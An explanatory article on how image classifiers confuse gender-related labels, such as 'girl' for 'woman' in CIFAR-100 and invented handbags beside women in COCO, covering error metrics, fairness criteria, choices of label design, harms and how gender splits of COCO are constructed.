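# Gender-related label confusion in image classifiers

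## What label confusion is and when it is unfair

An image classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels from a list, such as "dog", "bus" or "woman", to a photograph. Label confusion occurs when the program mixes up a particular pair of labels far more often than most other pairs. When the labels concern people, these mistakes can follow a pattern related to gender. One classifier labels a photograph of a grown woman "girl". Another labels a photograph of a woman with no handbag both "woman" and "handbag", presumably because the two often appeared together in its training pictures.

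Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022) measured both mistakes in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*. On small images with one label each, their neural network mixed up girls and women in 15.5% of the test images that showed one or the other. On everyday scenes with several labels each, a different network scored about 4% for handbag and woman, which is the average of how often it reported a handbag beside a woman who had none and how often it reported a woman beside a handbag when no woman was there.

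These older numbers come from ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, networks designed in the mid-2010s. Newer systems describe absent objects much less often. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found very few absent objects in picture descriptions by multimodal language models, which take in images and produce text. The errors that remain still partly reflect which objects appeared together in training. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) found that 16% to 20% of absent objects were the ones that appeared most often in the training data with an object already in the model's output. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to 70% accuracy on the same small images, and it also mislabeled girls as women and women as girls. That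 result doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

### The two datasets

The small images come from CIFAR-100, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a larger collection of tiny web pictures. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. There are 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Five of the classes form a "people" group: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Each image has exactly one label, so a picture of a man holding a baby must be labeled either "man" or "baby".

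People also struggle with images of that size. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 adults to label the pictures in the people group, and when participants saw an image again, they changed their answer 17% of the time. They often called girls women but called women girls much less often, whereas the network made both mistakes. So blurry pictures and vague age boundaries explain some of the confusion, but labeling a woman "girl" looks more like the network's own error than labeling a girl "woman" does.

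The everyday scenes come from COCO, short for Common Objects in Context. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, planned 91 object categories and released 80. They deliberately collected cluttered pictures, for instance by searching for "dog + car" instead of "dog", because a search for one object tends to return uncluttered pictures of it. The average image contains 3.5 categories and 7.7 separate objects, and only a tenth contain a single category. For each picture, eight crowd workers marked which categories it contained. Each picture also has five written captions.

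COCO has a category for "person" but none for "man" or "woman". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used the captions to add the distinction, so the labels record perceived gender, the gender a caption writer attributed to the person in the picture. Splitting "person" in two brings the list to 81 labels, and Zhong and colleagues measured the handbag error on this version.

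### From scores to labels

Both kinds of classifier score every label on their list, and a simple rule turns the scores into an answer.

A single-label classifier, such as one trained on CIFAR-100, gives each image only the label with the highest score. The scores usually add up to 1. If a picture of a woman gets 0.44 for "girl", 0.41 for "woman" and 0.15 for the other 98 labels combined, the classifier outputs "girl" instead of "woman", even though the two scores are close.

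A multi-label classifier, the kind that suits COCO, decides separately whether each label applies. It reports a label when that label's score is above a cut-off called the decision threshold. If a picture scores 0.93 for "woman" and 0.58 for "handbag", the classifier reports both labels with a threshold of 0.5 but only "woman" with a threshold of 0.6. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that works the same way. The model gives an email a probability of being spam, and the developer picks the probability at which it goes into the spam folder. In a multi-label classifier, a confusion error therefore usually adds a false label, such as "handbag" for a woman who has none, to an answer that is otherwise right.

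### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the true labels with the labels the model predicted. The one below uses invented numbers for 1,000 pictures of women, 200 of which include a handbag.

| | Model reports a handbag | Model reports no handbag |
|---|---|---|
| Handbag in the picture (200) | 150 | 50 |
| No handbag in the picture (800) | 80 | 720 |

The 80 pictures in the lower left are false positives like those in the running example, where the model reports a handbag for a woman who has none. The false positive rate is the share of pictures without a handbag for which the model reports one (80 out of 800, or 10%). The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real handbags that the model finds (150 out of 200, or 75%). Precision is the share of reported handbags that are real (150 out of 230, or 65%).

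Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 87%, but a program that never reported a handbag would still get 80%. The textbook chapter *From Probabilities to Classification* gives this imbalance between common and rare outcomes as the reason accuracy alone is often a poor way to judge a model.

All of these figures come from one threshold. Suppose a developer raises it, and the model now detects 110 of the real handbags and produces only 32 false positives. The false positive rate drops from 10% to 4% and precision rises to 77%, but the true positive rate falls to 55%. The model's scores are the same as before, so a report of its error rates means little without the threshold that produced them.

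For a single-label classifier, the confusion matrix has a row and a column for every class, so the one for CIFAR-100 is 100 by 100. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. The share of women the model labels as girls is in the "woman" row and "girl" column, and the opposite mistake is in the "girl" row and "woman" column.

Mean average precision, or mAP, is the usual overall score for multi-label classifiers, and it needs no threshold. For one label, such as "handbag", a tester ranks all the images by their handbag score, goes down the list, and records the precision so far at each image that really has a handbag. The average of these values is the label's average precision. If there are five images and the first and third have handbags, the values are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all labels. The COCO network of Zhong and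 colleagues had an mAP of 0.67.

### Confusion errors and bias errors

Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, reviewed publicly reported failures of image software and found two root causes. A confusion error is an unusually high rate of mistakes between two particular labels. Their examples include a model that reports a computer mouse beside a keyboard when there is no mouse, and one that mistakes cellos for violins. A bias error is a difference in how strongly the model confuses each of two related labels with a third. On COCO, they found that a model associated skiing, snowboarding and surfing more closely with men and labelled some women on skis and surfboards as men. A model can tell men from women well in general and still have a bias error.

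So far, the handbag case shows only a confusion error. Whether it is unfair to women depends on how the model performs on pictures of men. Suppose the same model runs on 1,000 pictures of men, 40 of which include a handbag. It finds the handbag in 20 of those 40 and wrongly reports one in 24 of the other 960.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% |
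| Precision | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 96% |

The model reports a handbag for 10% of women without one, four times the rate for men without one. If the men's rate were also 10%, the right conclusion would be that the model is bad at recognizing handbags. Precision, however, is higher for women, meaning that a reported handbag is more likely to be real if the person is a woman. Precision is lower for men because so few of them have handbags that even a handful of false reports outnumbers the true ones. Someone who compared only precision would conclude that the model treats men worse.

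The real figure of 4% for handbag and woman is evidence of a mistake, but it isn't enough to establish a bias error. Zhong and colleagues chose the pair because it was fairly confused and involved gender, and their main results include no matching figure for handbag and man. They did compare women and men for skis, where the network's confusion scores differed by 25 percentage points, which is good evidence of a bias error.

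Some mistakes are objectionable regardless of how error rates compare between groups, because the wrong label demeans the person who gets it. The best-known case is from 2015, when Google's photo app tagged Black people as gorillas. Labeling a grown woman "girl" is much milder, but it can belittle her even if the model labels men "boy" equally often.

A large gap is not necessarily unfair. One of the biggest bias errors that Tian and colleagues found in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was that it confused Siberian huskies with Eskimo dogs but not with rapeseed. This meets the definition of bias between Eskimo dogs and rapeseed, but it isn't unfair to anyone. The calculation only measures differences in treatment, so deciding whether a difference is unfair takes a separate judgement about who bears the error and how it harms them.

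### Equal error rates and what an overall score hides

The most common formal version of the comparison between women and men is equalized odds, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires that, among pictures with the same true label, the model's answer does not depend on the group. For a yes-or-no label like "handbag", this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the invented model fails on both. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also describes a weaker condition, predictive equality, which requires only equal false positive rates. This fits the case of the woman without a handbag better, since the complaint there is about a false report. Neither condition requires the model to report handbags equally often for women and men. If more of the women in the pictures carry handbags, a perfect classifier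 will report more of them and still pass. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage over demographic parity, which requires equal reporting rates and which the perfect classifier would therefore fail.

Overall scores are a poor guide to label confusion and whether it is unfair, as the two running cases show. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images, of which 200 show a girl or a woman. The network confuses the two labels on 31 of those 200, or 15.5%. Correcting all 31 would raise its accuracy only from 69.98% to 70.29%, a change most people would attribute to chance. Yet 15.5% is about fifty times the rate of roughly 0.3% that would be expected for any two classes if the network's mistakes were spread evenly over all the wrong labels.

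The contrast is clearer on COCO, where Zhong and colleagues tried several repairs on their network. The original and two of the altered versions had almost the same mAP (0.6701, 0.6698 and 0.6700), but their confusion scores for handbag and woman were 4.0%, 0.4% and 7.3%. A buyer who compared the three only on mAP would have missed this difference.

Checking each class separately does not solve the problem either, because a class's accuracy shows how many of its images were mislabelled but not which labels they received. Two classes can each be 80% accurate even if one has errors spread over dozens of labels and the other is nearly always mistaken for the same class. Errors can be concentrated in this way even when no class is short of training images. In CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100 with equal numbers of images per class, a network with 92% accuracy confused cats and dogs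 8.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the next worst pair.

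## Choosing the person labels and deciding which mistakes do harm

A classifier can only confuse labels that are on its list. If the list has "person" but neither "girl" nor "woman", the classifier will never call a woman a girl, though it may still mislabel objects, such as by reporting a handbag she isn't carrying. So when developers write the list, before any training, they decide much of what a test can find. Adding just one label, "child", to the options for CLIP, an OpenAI model that accepts any text as a label, changed the labels it gave to young people.

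### Whether to have gendered labels at all

Many products don't need to classify people by gender. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) gives the example of a company that advertises beauty products. A "makeup" label would serve the company better than "woman", because its ads would reach everyone who wears makeup. The paper suggests using "person" together with labels for visible things, such as a beard or a dress.

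Google made a similar choice in February 2020. Its Cloud Vision service, which labels images for other companies' software, began returning "person" instead of "man" or "woman" (The Next Web, *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias*, 2020). In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, Google said that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance and that the labels conflicted with its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Equal error rates for women and men might resolve the concern about bias, but if gender can't be inferred from appearance, a gender label is a guess even when it is correct.

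Keyes (2018) makes the first argument in *The Misgendering Machines*. Keyes reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, from 1995 to 2017, and checked whether they assumed that there are only two genders, that a person's gender never changes, and that it shows in the body. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, over 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and over 70% as unchangeable, and over 80% of those specifically about gender treated it as purely physical. These assumptions leave out transgender people. Keyes also cites sociological research that found people judge each other's gender partly from posture, dress and voice, and only afterwards give the body as their reason.

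To measure how often the guesses are wrong, Scheuerman and colleagues ran 2,450 Instagram photos through the gender classifiers of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. There were 350 photos for each of seven hashtags that people used to describe their own gender.

| Hashtag | Average share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Woman | 98.3% |
| Man | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 70.5% |
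| Agender, genderqueer or nonbinary | 0% |

The last figure is zero because the services could return only "male" or "female", and more training would not raise it as long as those were the only two labels. The models date from 2019, and newer ones may do better on trans women and trans men.

The main reply is that without a record of gender, nobody can tell whether a classifier fails women more often than men. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested Google's service on official portraits of members of the US Congress before Google dropped its gender labels. It recognized the women in 75.5% of their portraits and the men in 85.8%. In pictures the politicians had posted on Twitter, it recognized 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men whom human coders could see. The coders judged gender by appearance. Schwemmer and colleagues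 accept that this is a poor measure of gender identity but consider it a good measure of the stereotypes about appearance that may influence the model.

That argument suits the handbag case, where a network reports handbags beside people with long hair and dresses, because the test depends on how a person looks. It works poorly for misgendering, because a coder who misreads a trans man may make the same mistake as the model. Testing for misgendering requires people's own descriptions of their gender, which is why Scheuerman and colleagues used hashtags. They too accept that gender data can help reduce gender bias, though they warn that it could leak or be misused.

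Much of the dispute goes away if the labels a model outputs are kept separate from the gender annotations used to test it. A developer can drop "man" and "woman" from the model's outputs and still test it on pictures annotated with perceived or self-reported gender, which several datasets provide. Google's decision didn't prevent anyone from checking whether its service finds "person" or "handbag" equally often for women and men. However, the tester still has to sort people by gender, often without asking them.

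Another objection comes from accessibility. Blind and low-vision people rely on alt text, a written description that software reads aloud. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which these users wanted to know the gender, race and looks of people in photos on social networks, though users in other interviews preferred concrete visual details to identity labels. Facebook's automatic alt text left gender out because the company considered it too complex and personal to read from a photo. The tool mentioned beards and jewelry, so users could still guess a person's gender. Its descriptions could also be very sparse, such as "Ten people, car" for a photo of President Kennedy's car in Dallas moments before his assassination.

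Leaving gender out can also omit what a picture is about. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) imagine a system that tags a photo of women marching for the vote only as "people", "walking" and "street". They conclude that the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might reasonably remove labels that could demean people, while the developers of a tool for blind users might decide that leaving a group unlabeled is worse than occasionally applying a wrong label.

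### Four ways to write the list

Using separate classes for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", as CIFAR-100 does, reveals the most about errors because the confusion matrix shows how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others. But a single-label classifier must then choose age and gender together, which can cause other errors. Suppose a picture of a woman scores 0.38 for "girl", 0.36 for "woman", 0.20 for "man" and 0.06 for "boy". The classifier outputs "girl", even though the two adult labels total 0.56 and the two female labels total 0.74.

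If the list instead has "person" with separate attributes for age and gender, and those sums are the attribute scores, the model gets both right. The model can still mistake a woman for a girl, but this now counts as an age error, and a table of age errors for everyone together may hide whom they affect. If a model takes 15% of women and 5% of men for children, a test with equal numbers of women and men shows an error rate of 10%. The tester has to split the age errors by gender to see the difference. This design also lets a product use one attribute without the other, so a filter for children's pictures can run without any gender label.

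Using only the label "person" prevents every mix-up between women, men, girls and boys, including misgendering. But it doesn't work for a filter that needs age, and it can hide the fact that a model overlooks some people more than others. In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues ran 597 standardized portraits, all with gray T-shirts and neutral expressions, through six commercial image taggers. Google's tagger gave 94% of the women and 70% of the men no tag such as "person" or "human". Taggers return only a few labels per picture, so a missing "person" may mean that other labels ranked higher, but the pictures were nearly identical except for the person shown. The fault isn't inherent in the design, since Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers applied "person" to every portrait.

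This design also doesn't stop a model from predicting handbags that aren't there in pictures of women. The results no longer include the label "woman", but the pictures still contain cues such as long hair and dresses, and *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023) argues that removing such cues from the data is largely infeasible. Testers then need separate gender annotations to see the pattern.

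The fourth design lets the model abstain, or give no label, when it is unsure. Facebook's tool showed a label only when the model was about 80% confident, and it required up to 98% for some sensitive ones. Two museums that Hanley and colleagues studied similarly told their human writers to write "person" unless the gender is evident or verifiable. Abstaining prevents only the mistakes the model is unsure about. In the test by Scheuerman and colleagues, Clarifai's classifier misgendered a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket at a confidence of 0.951, which would pass an 80% threshold but not a 98% one.

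Abstention can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 women with 3 errors, and 80 of 100 men with 4 errors. The error rate among labeled people is 5% for both groups, but 40 women and 20 men get no label. A fair comparison includes both the share of people without a label and the share with a wrong one.

### Mistakes that look alike in a confusion matrix

In a confusion matrix, ten women labeled as girls, ten girls labeled as women, and ten men labeled as women each count as ten errors. The consequences of these errors depend on what the product does with the label.

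| Mistake | Photo search | Description for a blind user | Filter that depends on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman called girl | A search for "woman" misses her | The user takes an adult for a child | An adult's picture gets a child's restrictions |
| Girl called woman | A search for "girl" misses her | The user takes a child for an adult | A child's picture loses its protection |
| Man called woman | A search for "man" misses him | The user may call him "she" | No direct effect |
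| Handbag invented beside a woman | A search for "handbag" returns a wrong picture | The user may mention a bag that isn't there | No direct effect |
| Handbag missed beside a man | A search for "handbag" misses his picture | The user never learns of the bag | No direct effect |

In photo search, most of these mistakes are nuisances that users can see and ignore. A blind user can't check the description against the picture, and Facebook worried that a wrong label could lead someone to make an embarrassing remark about a friend's photo. For an age filter, calling a girl a woman is usually the worst mistake on the list. Calling a woman a girl also does harm, since it can block or remove pictures that adults are entitled to share.

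Some harms don't depend on practical consequences. Katzman and colleagues describe four representational harms, meaning damage to a group's standing in society. A system can reify a group by treating its boundaries as natural and visible, stereotype it, demean it by suggesting that its members deserve less respect, or erase it by failing to recognize the group or things closely tied to its identity. Katzman and colleagues also count denying individuals the chance to say who they are as a harm.

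Calling a woman "girl" is demeaning. In portraits of members of Congress, Schwemmer and colleagues found that Google's service labeled some women "girl" and some men "gentleman". Amazon's service labeled women "teen", "girl" and "kid", although nobody in the dataset was younger than 34. Calling a girl "woman" doesn't belittle her in the same way and mainly does practical harm. Calling a man "woman" overrides his account of himself. For a trans man, it may also repeat the misgendering he faces every day, and several people in the Instagram sample wrote about the distress of being misgendered.

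The handbag label that the model wrongly added reflects a stereotype. Missed handbags can support the same stereotype, even though no label is false. If the model finds most women's handbags but only half of men's, as in the earlier hypothetical example, men make up an even smaller share of the search results for "handbag" than of the people photographed with one. Katzman and colleagues make a similar point about systems that tag men with professions and women with looks, where the choice of tags reinforces a stereotype even when every tag is correct.

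### Which mistakes people find harmful

Researchers have often relied on their own sense of which errors are stereotypes. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States, half women and half men, about the 80 objects in COCO. Each participant saw some of the objects and said whether Americans associate them with women, men or neither. The handbag was the clearest case, with 21 of the 23 people who saw it calling it a stereotype of women. But more than half of the participants agreed on only 13 of the 80 objects, and nobody called keyboards or traffic lights a stereotype of either gender.

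Only 1 of 25 people called skis a stereotype of men, yet the network of Zhong and colleagues showed a gap of 25 percentage points between women and men for skis. A large bias error can therefore involve an object that few people see as gendered. Nearly everyone sees handbags as gendered, but the confusion score for handbag and woman is much smaller. The ski error can still do harm, since it can lead a model to call a woman on skis a man.

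Wang and colleagues then tested whether seeing such errors affects people's beliefs, attitudes or behavior. They showed 600 participants a page of search results with five correct pictures and three wrong ones. The wrong pictures showed women in the results for "oven", men in the results for "oven", or women in the results for "bowl", which carries no stereotype. Another version used hair dryers and toothbrushes. The participants tagged and captioned new pictures, then saw the search results again and answered questions about women. The three groups showed no statistically significant differences on any of the measures. One short exposure is a weak test of an effect that might take years to build up.

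People rated some errors as more harmful than others. In one experiment, 100 participants rated errors from 0 (not at all harmful) to 9 (extremely harmful). In another, 300 participants rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving a wider range of objects. The table shows how much higher participants rated errors that fit a stereotype, such as wrongly reporting that a woman is wearing a skirt.

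| Comparison | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Against neutral errors, 100 participants | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Against errors that violate a stereotype, 100 participants | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Against neutral errors, 300 participants | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Against errors that violate a stereotype, 300 participants | +0.25 | −0.34 |

The differences are modest on a ten-point scale, but women consistently rated errors that fit a stereotype as worse. In the larger experiment, men objected more to errors that violate a stereotype, such as a skirt wrongly reported on a man. This difference came from things people wear. For example, men minded lipstick more on a man than on a woman, but they rated the two kinds of error about equally for objects that nobody wears. The participants were mostly white, all took part online, and could choose only "male"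 or "female" on the survey platform, so the results may not hold for other groups. The experiments also tested errors about objects, and didn't measure how a woman feels when a program calls her "girl".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the men's reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give it less weight if so. The experiment didn't test either explanation. But a developer who followed the men's ratings would require stronger evidence before reporting a skirt on a man, so the model would miss more men who wear skirts.

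A stricter threshold for everyone has a similar drawback, because the model would miss more real handbags, including those men carry. As a starting point, Wang and colleagues suggest that developers set separate penalties for false reports and missed objects, which requires them to decide whose harm to reduce first.

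## Building a gender split of COCO

Testing for the handbag error requires both COCO's object labels and the gender labels that researchers take from its captions. How they take the gender labels affects the result, because even a small choice, such as whether to count "girl" as a gender word, changes which pictures are in the test.

### The original procedure

Zhao and colleagues built the split that much later work follows. They took three steps:

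1. They searched the five captions of each picture for "man" and "woman". One mention in one caption was enough to mark the picture.
2. They removed pictures whose captions mentioned both.
3. They removed objects that did not occur with a man or woman at least 100 times in the training pictures. This left 66 of COCO's 80 objects.

If four captions say "a person at a bus stop" and the fifth says "a woman waiting for a bus", the picture counts as showing a woman. If one of the other captions mentions a man standing next to her, the picture is excluded. The last step removes objects that rarely appear with people, since comparing women and men for those objects would use only a handful of pictures.

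Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) followed this procedure in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. Their split has 22,826 pictures for training, 5,367 for validation, which is used to tune the model, and 5,473 for testing. The total of 33,666 is a little over a quarter of the COCO pictures with public labels.

The training set has 16,225 pictures of men and 6,601 of women, so women make up 29%. The imbalance is much greater for some objects. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020), 90% of the pictures with surfboards show only men. This leaves few pictures for testing how a model treats women with surfboards.

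Other papers give different counts for what seems to be the same data. Zhao and colleagues list 25,000 pictures, while *Uncurated Image Text Datasets Shedding Light on Demographic Bias* (Garcia, 2023) lists 33,889 for their labels. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) uses 18,177 pictures for training, 4,545 for validation and 10,795 for testing, or 33,517 in total.

That total is close to Wang and colleagues' 33,666, but the test set is twice as large. Judging by the set sizes, Wang and colleagues seem to have split COCO's validation pictures in half for tuning and testing. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang seem to have tested on all of them and taken their tuning pictures from the training set.

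The size of the test set matters most for rare combinations of object and gender. If an object appears in 100 training pictures of women, the smaller test set should have about 24 such pictures. One extra miss would raise the model's miss rate for that object in pictures of women by about four percentage points.

### What becomes of the "person" label

Once pictures have gender labels, COCO's "person" category is partly redundant. Wang and colleagues removed it. In most of their experiments, the model predicted only objects, and they used the gender labels only for analysis. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang kept "person" as an object category and trained the model to predict gender as well.

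Tian et al. and Zhong et al. used the 81-label version, which replaces "person" with "man" and "woman". Zhong et al.'s handbag score needs a version like this because it also counts cases where the model wrongly predicts a woman alongside a handbag. If a model predicts only objects, a tester can still compare how often it wrongly predicts handbags for women and for men.

Zhong and colleagues describe the 81-label version as otherwise the same dataset as COCO. But many COCO captions use words like "person", "skier" or "people" and never mention gender. If a picture captioned this way stays in the data with neither gender label, a model that correctly reports a woman in it is counted as wrong. The other versions avoid this problem.

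The effect on the handbag score could be large. For example, if 12 of 100 pictures with a handbag but no "woman" label show a woman whom the captions call a person, a perfect model would predict both "handbag" and "woman" for those 12 and appear to be wrong about "woman" 12% of the time. The score averages this rate with the rate of wrongly predicted handbags, so the labels alone would add six percentage points. The network's actual score was only 4%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how the split handled these pictures.

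Removing every picture whose captions contain no gender word fixes this but changes what the test measures. The remaining pictures with a handbag and no woman are all pictures of men, at least according to the captions. If a classifier reports a woman in one of them, it has usually mistaken a man for a woman. In the full dataset, it could also have reported a woman in a picture that shows only a handbag left on a bench.

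### Mixed groups

Removing pictures with both women and men makes errors easier to interpret. If a model wrongly predicts a handbag in a picture of a man and a woman, it is unclear whether to count the error under women or men. But removing these pictures also excludes couples, many families and most mixed workplaces from the test, and a photo app will have to process many such pictures. A model could do well on pictures with only one gender and still assign every handbag in a mixed crowd to a woman.

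The rule also depends on the caption writers, who may not mention everyone in the picture. If a man is in the foreground with several women behind him, all five captions may mention only him, and the picture stays in the data as a picture of a man. If one of the women has a handbag, it counts as a man's picture with a handbag, because the labels apply to whole pictures and don't show who is carrying what.

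The opposite mistake happens when caption writers disagree about one person. If four write "woman" and the fifth writes "man", the picture is excluded as though it showed two people. This removes people whose gender is hard to see, who are probably also hard for a classifier to label, so error rates measured on the remaining pictures are likely to be too low.

### Girls, boys and children

The 2017 paper describes a search for two words, but later lists are longer. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also searched for "boy", "girl", "lady", "gentleman", "mother", "father" and a few others. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) added pronouns, more family words such as "son" and "aunt", and jobs such as "waiter" and "policewoman". In both lists, "girl" counts as female, "boy" as male, and "child" as neither.

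The table shows what each list would do with a picture if all five captions were the same. The captions are invented.

| Caption | "Man" and "woman" only | Zhao, Andrews and Xiang | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with a handbag | Woman | Woman | Woman |
| A girl with a handbag | No label | Woman | Woman |
| A child with a handbag | No label | No label | No label |
| A man holding a little girl | Man | Removed as mixed | Removed as mixed |
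| A woman walking with her son | Woman | Woman | Removed as mixed |
| A waiter carrying plates | No label | No label | Man |

A longer list matches more people, but it also matches more mixed groups, which have to be removed, so the dataset isn't always larger. It can also shift the balance of objects. Images of parents with children of the other gender are removed, and these presumably show teddy bears and kitchen tables more often than images of other adults do. Grouping girls with women could also make handbags look less typical of that group, if girls carry them less often.

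None of these splits can test whether a model mistakes women for girls, because the short list mostly excludes girls and the longer lists give them the same label as women.

People often call grown women girls, so a "girl" class made by searching the captions for that word could include women. A model that labeled those women as girls would then be scored as correct. The test needs age labels from annotators who were asked about age, or at least classes that annotators checked, as in CIFAR-100.

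### Which objects stay in

COCO labels handbags, so the handbag case works with any version that keeps the object. The 52 objects that Zhao, Andrews and Xiang used include handbags, skis and surfboards, but not snowboards, boats, keyboards or computer mice. Zhao and colleagues had kept those four and found them more often with men.

The difference probably comes from the wording of the rule for including objects. *Men Also Do Laundry* states in its main text that an object had to occur more than 100 times with "either" group, but its appendix has "both". The shorter list fits "both" better. For example, an object with 900 pictures of men and 60 of women would be included under "either" but not under "both".

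The stricter rule is useful because sixty training pictures of women may leave only about 15 in a small test set, too few for a reliable error rate. But the objects that fail this rule tend to be the ones most strongly associated with one gender, where a biased model is most likely to make mistakes. A study that drops them may find less bias simply because it leaves out the worst cases. The tester could keep these objects in a separate list and report the number of pictures next to each error rate.

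### When the labels contain the bias

The people who wrote COCO's captions were describing scenes and had no instructions for determining gender. If a face was small or hidden, they may have relied on clothing, hair or activity. They might have written "a woman" for a person with a handbag who faces away from the camera, and "a man" for a snowboarder in a helmet and goggles. The gender label then contains the association the tester is looking for.

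A test set might contain 100 people with handbags, all facing away from the camera. Seventy are women and 30 are men, but the captions call all of them women. A classifier that labels anyone with a handbag a woman would get a perfect score despite being wrong about 30 people, while one that recognized the 30 men would be marked wrong 30 times. If the training captions contain the same mistake, the network also learns from 100 pictures labeled as women with handbags and none labeled as men.

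It is unclear how often this happens in COCO, but it can't explain the whole imbalance between women and men. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Dora Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) used manual gender labels and still found more men than women.

More careful annotators may not solve the problem either, because they see the same pictures. Meister found gender cues throughout COCO, including in the outline of a person's body. An annotator asked directly about gender may still rely on a handbag when no other cue is visible.

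The object labels also contain errors. If the crowd workers overlooked a small handbag, a model's correct detection of it counts as a false positive. If 20 of the 80 false positives for women in the earlier invented example were real but unlabeled handbags, the false positive rate would be 60 out of 780, or 7.7%, instead of 10%.

Missing labels matter more if they differ by gender. A worker who expects women to have handbags may look harder for one beside a woman, so unlabeled handbags would be more common beside men. When the model correctly detected those handbags, they would be counted as false positives for men, making a real bias against women look smaller. Testers can check for this quickly by looking at the images behind the false positives, usually only a few dozen per object.

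COCO has no category for many things visible in its images, such as dresses and necklaces. A model may report a handbag because the image contains a dress, and a researcher couldn't tell this from the labels. Wang and colleagues give the example of children in pictures of cooking. If nobody labels the children, a researcher can balance the numbers of women and men who cook without noticing that children appear more often with the women.

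### Better gender labels for COCO

The most useful improvement so far is the set of labels that Dora Zhao and colleagues collected from crowd workers in 2021. According to Garcia, it covers 28,315 people in 15,762 of COCO's validation pictures and records perceived gender and skin tone. Workers could also answer that they were unsure. Each person has a separate gender label, whereas the caption method gives one to the whole picture. A tester can therefore keep pictures of mixed-gender groups and use the positions COCO records for people and handbags to see who is nearest to the bag.

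These labels still record perceived gender, and they cover only validation pictures, so they suit testing better than training. A developer could train on the larger set of caption labels and test on the crowdsourced ones. That way, caption writers' mistakes wouldn't count as correct answers during testing.

Another remedy is to keep a picture only if two sources agree on its label. Xiang and colleagues started from the crowdsourced COCO labels and kept pictures that showed exactly one person and had captions that matched the crowdsourced label. They set aside 20% of each gender's pictures as examples to show the models, which gave 805 examples (538 men and 267 women). From the rest, they tested on 2,130 pictures, with equal numbers of women and men.

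Those numbers imply that only about 4,000 of the 15,762 pictures passed. Most of the others may have failed because they showed several people, so the drop doesn't measure how often captions and crowd workers disagree. But it does show how many pictures have to be discarded to get clean labels. A sample of 1,065 women is large enough to test whether a model calls them men, but only a small fraction of them will have any particular object, such as a handbag.

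For a second dataset, Densely Captioned Images, Xiang and colleagues compared two captions of each picture, a short summary and a description of further details. They kept only the 371 of 7,805 pictures in which both captions indicated the same gender and neither suggested more than one person. Comparing captions catches careless mistakes but does little to catch those caused by a shared stereotype. If a handbag is taken as a sign of a woman in both captions, they will agree, whether one person wrote them or two.

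Researchers can also select pictures by hand, as Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) did for *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. The first author labeled COCO pictures that showed a single person in the foreground and left out those where gender was unclear because of poor light, an obstructed view or a lack of distinctive features. The resulting set has 915 pictures of women and 915 of men.

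Manual selection avoids the worst caption errors, but one annotator can't provide a measure of disagreement. Leaving out people without distinctive features also favors women and men who look the way the annotator expects. The training, validation and test sets have 1,198, 257 and 257 pictures, which is 118 short of the stated total of 1,830.

The crowdsourced labels are the best of these options for the handbag test. They are the only ones that keep mixed groups, and they leave enough pictures to study individual objects.

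### Datasets made for fairness tests

Three other datasets avoid captions. Google's Open Images MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), released in 2021, adds labels for every visible person to part of Open Images, a large collection of web photographs. Meta released FACET in 2023 to test whether models recognize people in different jobs and activities equally well. Sony AI's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), released in 2025, consists of pictures that people agreed to provide for the benchmark.

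| | MIAP | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 pictures | About 32,000 pictures of 50,000 people | 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people |
| Source of the gender label | Annotators | Annotators | The people pictured, who gave their pronouns |
| Age label | Annotators' impression | Annotators' impression | Age given by the people pictured, all adults |
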